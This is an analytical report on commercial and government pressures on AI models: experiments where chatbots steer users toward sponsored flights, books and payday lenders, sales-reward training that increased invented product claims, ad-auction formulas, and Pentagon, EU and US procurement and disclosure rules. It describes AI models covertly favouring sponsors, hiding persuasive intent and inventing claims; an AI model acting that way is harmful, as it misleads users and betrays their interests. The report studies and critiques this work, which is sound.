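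Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, later repeated this part of the study on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and found that a larger commission did not make it recommend the sponsored flight more often. At a commission of 1%, the model recommended that flight to 15% of customers with $500 and 93% of customers with $200,000. At a commission of 20%, the figures were 10% and 90%. A salesperson trying to maximise the site's income would have pushed harder for the larger commission. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have responded more to the word "sponsored" than to the size of the commission.

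When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A company that added this instruction without testing it could make its chatbot recommend sponsored products more often.

### A replication with twelve models

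Maier and colleagues also repeated Wu and colleagues' main tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53%. The effect is therefore not limited to the models that Wu and colleagues chose.

Maier and colleagues then tried adding a short request to the user's message.

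| What the user added | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most successful request asked for a table and also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. The paper's title credits the table, but the instruction had nearly the same effect without one. This suggests that users should state what they want the model to optimise. That is easy with flights, where most people care about price and the site has listed every option, but it would be harder for someone choosing a lawyer or a mattress. A table also can't include a cheaper product that the company never shows to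 the model.

None of this helps people who do not suspect a sponsor, and it does little for someone in financial trouble who wants advice and has no list of prices to compare. The OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. A program counted these answers by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it also counted warnings against such loans. After reading 30 replies, the researchers put the resulting overcount below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish this, since the error rate could be nearly 10% even if the sample contained no mistakes. Even with an error rate that high, the rate of promotion would still be very high. Claude was not among the twelve models, so these results do not contradict its near-zero rate in the original study.

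A second language model, the judge, read each answer and decided which flight it recommended, and the flight results depended heavily on which judge was used. On the same 1,000 answers, GPT-4o found sponsored recommendations in 47%, an open-weight OpenAI model in 65% and GPT-4o mini in 71%. An early attempt gave a rate of 4.7% because the judge had used up its output limit on reasoning before giving a verdict. Comparisons between models or between prompts under the same judge are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. The effect of the table request appeared with every judge.

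### Whether people follow the advice

In the tests described above, researchers wrote the customers' messages, so no real customer could accept or reject the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, in which a random fifth of the books were designated "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book.

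A "Sponsored" label and a warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance, so transparency alone appears to be a weak defence. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% noticed any bias.

Salvi and colleagues used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and found no significant differences between them. The models in the flight tests, which had received only a suggestion, differed greatly. The tasks were too different to compare closely, but a firm instruction to sell may override much of the restraint that some models show when they have a choice.

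The chatbots seldom invented facts, so an advertising regulator looking for false claims would find little to object to. They wrote warmly about sponsored books and gave the others caveats or short, flat descriptions. Treating the other books this way predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored ones did.

It is less clear that the participants lost anything. They could exchange their book for a dollar, and the participants the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. About five percentage points fewer kept them after learning of the sponsorship. But the books were free and a reader may enjoy many different novels, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot could persuade people to pay double for a flight.

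People may prefer answers with hidden advertising. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that sometimes worked product promotions into its answers. About half of those who saw a disclosure still noticed no ads. People who saw no disclosure rated the answers with ads as more credible and helpful than answers without them, though participants called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. A company that relied on user ratings to catch slanted advice could therefore reward it.

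### Training on simulated customers

Unlike the experiments above, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) rewarded models for making sales. It used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. A model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou repeated the experiment with candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and with news articles and simulated social media users.

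In rejection fine-tuning, the first of two training methods, the model learns to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. This should teach the model which parts of a pitch worked, and text feedback produced slightly larger gains on average.

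El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to check for deception and other faults. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that training had not improved would win 50% of contests.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
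| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description mentioned no such material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78. The simulated audience could not check such details, so it did not penalize the models for inventing ones that sounded good.

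The paper's headline figures make the pattern look clearer than it was. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

The percentages also describe changes in very small numbers of messages. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much less likely to be chance.

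El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, defined by facts such as age and income instead of by biography. With this audience, the average rise in election disinformation disappeared, and the rise in false social media posts shrank from 71% to 9%. Deceptive sales pitches, however, increased for both models, with both methods and both audiences. That consistency is better evidence than any single percentage, though all the runs for each model started from the same untrained version.

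Real people also chose one trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which shows that learning to persuade simulated buyers can carry over to humans. But the participants read only the descriptions, while actual customers can also read reviews, return a watch case that isn't silicone and avoid the seller afterwards. El and Zou acknowledge that such feedback might discourage lying.

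The study shows that a sales objective can encourage lying even when nobody has deliberately put lies in the training data. The deception appeared in the same kinds of message that the models had learned to write, so the study does not show the wider effect that Betley and colleagues found, in which training on insecure code changed answers to unrelated questions. Developers have paid less attention to the danger of deception in sales than in politics. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, the service rejected the election data but had no comparable block on sales.

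### Adding an advertiser's value to the objective

A platform could also set the trade-off between advertisers and users by formula. Let p(x) be the probability that the normal model gives answer x, and v(x) the value of that answer to an advertiser. The platform chooses new probabilities, q(x), to maximise

Σ q(x)v(x) − β Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

The first sum is the average value to the advertiser. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the normal ones, and is zero if they haven't moved. β (beta) is the price of moving. To find the best q, the platform sets the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is

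q(x) = p(x)exp(v(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x)exp(v(x)/β) over all the answers. Each answer's normal probability grows by a factor that depends on what the advertiser would gain from it.

Suppose the normal model recommends a sponsored product with probability 0.30. The recommendation is worth 1 to the advertiser, and any other answer is worth 0.

| β | Weight of sponsored product | Weight of other answers | New probability of sponsored product |
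|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 × e = 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 × e² = 2.22 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 × e⁴ = 16.38 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The penalty gives some protection against irrelevant ads. At β = 0.5, a product's probability of being recommended would rise from its normal 0.01 to only 0.07. But if its maker valued the recommendation at 3 instead of 1, the probability would rise to 0.80. A large enough bid can get almost any irrelevant product recommended unless the platform limits bids or raises β.

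Divergence is also a poor measure of harm. If the normal model is equally likely to name either of two similar hotels, moving every user to the sponsored one does them very little harm. Moving every user from a $600 flight to a $1,200 one could produce the same divergence. The formula protects users only from answers that the normal model is unlikely to give, so it would offer little protection from payday lenders if the normal model often recommended them.

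*Token-Level Advertising* applies the formula to each token, a word or part of a word, as the model writes. The system estimates how much each possible next token would help each advertiser and uses these estimates to give each advertiser its own probabilities for the next token. It picks an advertiser at random, with better odds for those who have more to gain, and draws the next token from that advertiser's probabilities. It then raises the odds for advertisers whose probabilities made that token likely. The odds at the end of the answer determine who gets the ad. With n advertisers, the method's score is at most β log n below the best possible score. The tests used real search queries, but a model predicted the ads' value, and no advertisers or customers took part.

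*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* proposes finding the units in a language model that make it more likely to name a particular brand, then charging the advertiser to amplify a certain number of them. This doesn't change the prompt, so a user who asked the model to disregard instructions about sponsors would achieve nothing.

### Models already trained on clicks and sales

Developers use the same objective in ordinary post-training, with the reward in place of v(x). *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used it to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for businesses' ads. Meta collected versions of past ads that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which version would get more clicks. It then trained AdLlama to score well on that reward model, with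 a penalty for divergence. It also penalized length, because AdLlama tended to write ads that were too long.

Meta tested AdLlama on about 35,000 American advertisers in early 2024. Compared with a model that had learned only to imitate good ads, AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1% to 13% for that gain. Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Their main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads that businesses made, but not whether the new wording was accurate. Advertisers had to approve each version before it ran, which may catch some false claims, although they also have a reason to favor wording that gets clicks.

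Some evidence also suggests that sales training need not increase deception. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a shopping agent trained to prefer replies that had moved earlier customers towards a purchase. Another 34,000 training examples taught it not to invent discounts or make claims that were missing from the shop's catalogue. In a five-month trial on 100 websites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, compared with 0.56% for an agent running GPT-5.2, and customers did not return more orders.

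Tannenbaum's company sells Javo, and some of the results are odd. Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% more than no agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%. That would be surprising, because more than 90% of visitors ignored the chat window.

In a smaller test that is more informative about the objective, Tannenbaum trained a version of Javo without the 34,000 examples. This version scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark, 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01, but its success rate on retail tasks that required following a shop's rules was 58%, compared with 73% for the version trained with the examples. The original model, before any sales training, had scored 65% on these tasks. Rewarding sales alone therefore made the model worse at following rules, much as El and Zou's results would suggest. Adding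 examples of honest selling raised its success rate above the original model's and reduced its sales score only slightly.

Tannenbaum also gives a reason to be cautious about experiments with simulated customers. When researchers scored a group of models on this benchmark with two different simulated customers, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.24. A model that learns to please one simulated customer may not please another, let alone a real person.

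AdLlama writes ads, and Javo works for a shop and introduces itself as a shopping assistant. People expect neutral advice from a general assistant, and there is no public evidence that any company trains one to increase sales. If none does, technical difficulty is probably not the reason, since training Javo took 2,240 hours of chip time, or about three days on 32 chips.

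## Laws, purchasing rules and outside checks

Laws and large buyers can give a company reasons not to train its general assistant to sell, even if doing so would be easy. A government can ban a use, require tests before it buys, write conditions into a contract or make a company reveal who is paying it. These tools work only if someone can check whether the company complied, and officials learn far more from most of them than the public does.

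### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

It is more specific about how a weapon should behave. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and it must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. A developer could turn these requirements into tests, and therefore into an objective, much more easily than a phrase about human judgement.

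The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon meets the requirements. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) point out that the 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that failures were rare, and that the new version does not explain how much confidence is enough. The lack of a clear standard matters most for rare mistakes. Suppose a weapon makes 300 independent test attacks and never hits anything it shouldn't. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test attacks without a mistake.

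Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets requires new approval, so retraining a weapon can trigger another review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles. Officials can also waive the review for an "urgent military need". In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through the review, and in 2023 it would not say whether this was still true.

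The directive also applies only to weapon systems, which probably leaves out most of what Maven does. Maven recommends a target and an officer gives the order. Under the directive's definitions, a person has then selected the target, even if they studied it for only 20 seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system. The House of Representatives' defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

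Another policy, President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, did cover software that identifies targets. It required testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses, although agencies could waive them on broad grounds. President Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026. The memorandum that replaced it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

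The Pentagon's targeting plans suggest which way the update might go. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished manual approved in April that includes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be true because the passage is about future systems.

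The directive shows outsiders only what the Pentagon asks weapon designers to do. The tests it requires would also show how a weapon behaves, but officials don't normally release the results.

### How the Pentagon checks what it buys

Even officials may not learn much. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they evaluated a system's performance. Toh and Ayoub report that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. The unit's own review found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines from its website.

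Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of 268 major weapons systems. Spending through prototype agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. These agreements are exempt from many of the rules that let the government examine a supplier's costs, and suppliers can more easily keep the rights to technology the government paid them to develop.

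The army's augmented reality headsets show how expensive poor testing can be. In 2021 the army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to develop them. In 2022 auditors found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the headset in battle. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment.

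NSPM-11 is meant to give the government more control over AI after buying it. Systems must be reliable and "steerable", which the memorandum defines as meaning that their internal behaviour can be shaped to pursue given objectives. Agencies must also ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval.

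This is a reasonable precaution against a supplier withdrawing in wartime, but it could also affect the filters that OpenAI said it would run and update itself. The memorandum does not specify whether blocking a single request with a filter counts. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's promises on civil liberties "lip service".

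A much narrower rule may do more to reveal a customer's influence. Since September 8, 2026, Pentagon teams writing proprietary software may use an AI coding service only if the supplier guarantees that government data and prompts will not train outside models, and lets officials audit its use. The teams must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The signed guarantee limits how much government use can shape outside models, and the record would help officials notice when a developer had changed the system. Neither is public, and the rule covers only software development, not other uses such as intelligence analysis.

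In the defence act for 2026, Congress also required the Pentagon to have a standard way of assessing the AI models it already uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The assessment's usefulness will depend on what it measures. If it measures only speed and how often models refuse requests, developers will have a reason to make models faster and more compliant.

### Senators' questions and bills

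In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for work on classified networks but released almost nothing about the terms. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, sent Hegseth ten questions on July 6 and requested answers within two weeks. She asked for the full contracts, including changes proposed during negotiations. She also asked how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgement is appropriate, whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models.

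Warren observed that the only evidence of success the Pentagon had cited was how much its staff used AI. More than 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. The number of prompts is a poor measure of usefulness, since an analyst who asks a question five times because the first four answers were wrong adds five to the total.

Complete answers from the Pentagon would show what each side had asked for and signed, and perhaps how the models performed. They might not show whether any company had retrained a model or loosened its filters, because Warren did not ask that directly. A single senator also cannot compel the Pentagon to answer.

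Lawsuits can reveal information that purchasing rules and letters do not. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement from a case against xAI, in which the Pentagon's AI chief disclosed that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in Iran.

Several senators proposed stronger rules in May and June. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI used for force errs no more often than trained people. Maven would have failed this test, based on the figures published in 2024. The test is a good minimum standard, but it doesn't limit the total number of errors.

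Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present, which would address a gap in the army's exercises. It would apply however the Pentagon bought the system, including through a prototype agreement. According to Just Security, none of the bills specifies how much time a person needs to check a target. An officer could therefore have the power to stop every strike but be too busy to use it.

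The Senate Armed Services Committee put many of these ideas into its defence bill for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and let operators intervene. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Investigators could use those records to see how a system behaved and what it relied on, which would have helped after the Minab strike. The bill would give much of the testing to the office whose staff Hegseth halved and whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

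None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its own, less specific bill by four votes in July, while the Senate version stalled. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, but both bills expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes one first. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then take over the committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House committee, wants to examine contracts with private companies, and that Democrats have signalled they will also investigate federal agencies' AI surveillance tools. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so Warren may get better answers to her questions in 2027.

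### The "unbiased AI" order

Civilian agencies buy AI under memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. One from April 2025, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. Agencies must also publish inventories of how they use AI. One such inventory revealed the FBI's work with Amazon's Rekognition. These inventories can show that an agency uses a product, but not what the agency asked for or how the developer responded. Under a companion memo, M-25-22, agencies must stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

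While these memos mostly cover how agencies use AI, an order Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers what language models write. It allows agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

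OMB turned the order into purchasing rules with memo M-26-04 in December 2025. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their procedures. Contracts for language models must include the two principles, and a supplier that breaks them and fails to fix the problem may have to pay to remove its model. Suppliers must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results and information about training or system prompts. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

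The order addresses a model's answers more directly than any other purchasing rule in this area. It makes the request public and puts it into signed contracts, and an agency may learn from the documents what the developer changed. Complaints from users are weaker evidence about behaviour, because people are more likely to report answers they disagree with. The public sees few of the documents and cannot easily tell whether a company changed its model because of the order.

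Supporters of the order argue that taxpayers should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to a political cause. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The order does not regulate what companies sell to private customers. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, considered it fairly light-touch because a company can satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing its choices.

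Critics, including EFF, warned that the government was using its money to impose its own views, and that developers might abandon work that makes models less biased. The order gives these warnings some support because its only named example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", so developers can guess which kind of bias officials are most likely to look for. Developers may also prefer to maintain one model for everyone, so the government's idea of neutrality could also affect ordinary users.

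Neutrality is also hard to measure. Suppose an agency gives a model 100 pairs of requests, one to defend a left-wing policy and one to defend a right-wing policy, and counts how often it treats the two sides alike. A model that refuses all 200 requests gets a perfect score. The agency would need to score refusals and accuracy separately, much as NIST reports face recognition errors for each demographic group alongside overall accuracy. Hegseth's demand for benchmarks of "model objectivity" raises the same problem. NSPM-11 makes the problem more serious for defence suppliers because it adds "ideological bias" to the policies that can end a contract if a supplier repeatedly breaches them.

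### Face recognition under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act forbids some kinds of surveillance, whoever the customer is. Since February 2025, it has barred police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The European Parliament had voted for a complete ban in 2023, but member governments insisted on exceptions.

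The Act also bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. This limits a customer's influence at the data collection stage, because a company cannot lawfully sell police a search of faces collected this way. The ban applies less clearly to a company that uses such pictures only to train a model.

Breaking these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which gives developers a strong reason not to design forbidden products for European police. The Act does not ban searches of recorded images, the kind British police run against custody photos. It classes them as high-risk, which brings duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human checks that take effect later than the bans. Regulators can demand technical documents for such systems to learn how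 a developer built them. The public will see less, because police systems go into a closed section of the EU's register and reports on live face recognition contain only combined figures.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company supplies them. EU treaties leave national security to member states. The Act would therefore not cover a targeting system like Maven, or face recognition that an intelligence agency used only for national security. It would apply if a police force later used the same software to investigate ordinary crime. For dual-use products, the exemption depends on the customer's purpose. A contract can easily state that purpose, but a regulator would have difficulty checking it on a secret network.

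### Disclosure of ads in chatbots

Rules on advertising rely mainly on labels. The US Federal Trade Commission treats an ad as deceptive if its format misleads people about whether it is an ad. In 2023 its staff applied this to chatbots and wrote that people should know when an answer steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads, identify who paid for them and give the main reasons a person is seeing them. The largest platforms and search engines must also keep a public archive of ads. How much of the Act covers a chatbot depends on how regulators classify the chatbot.

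Utah has gone further for chatbots that offer mental health support. A 2025 law requires them to clearly identify any ad in a conversation and disclose the business relationship behind it. It also bars the company from using what a person writes to decide whether to show an ad for another product, which product to advertise, or how to present it. The second rule does more to limit the company's objective, because it removes the data an ad system would need to learn which disclosures lead to a sale. The law doesn't cover a general assistant merely because somebody talks to it about depression.

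Labels show that an advertiser paid, which is evidence of a signed agreement, but not whether the payment affected how the developer trained the model. Labels also did little to protect readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books. A law can require a label on a paid recommendation far more easily than on a general tendency to recommend expensive products, which a model might learn from sales data without any advertiser paying for a particular answer.

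### Evaluators inside the companies

People who can examine a company's models and records can detect such a habit more easily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

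With enough access, these evaluators could see how a developer changed a model and how the change affected its behaviour. They could put the same questions to Claude Gov and ordinary Claude, or to an OpenAI mission model and the model it came from. They could also check whether OpenAI considered advertising revenue when it chose which version of ChatGPT to release.

It is not public whether any of them may do this. Neither company has confirmed that the access covers its government models, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it covers the ad system. On classified networks, the evaluators would need the government's permission too, and even Anthropic could not see what users asked Claude Gov there. The evaluators could still test a copy before the company delivered it, if the contract allowed.

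The companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Those powers are reasonable for trade secrets and security flaws, but they could also cover a customer's requests, which are usually confidential. An evaluator might therefore be able to publish that a model had started refusing less often, but not that a customer had asked for the change.
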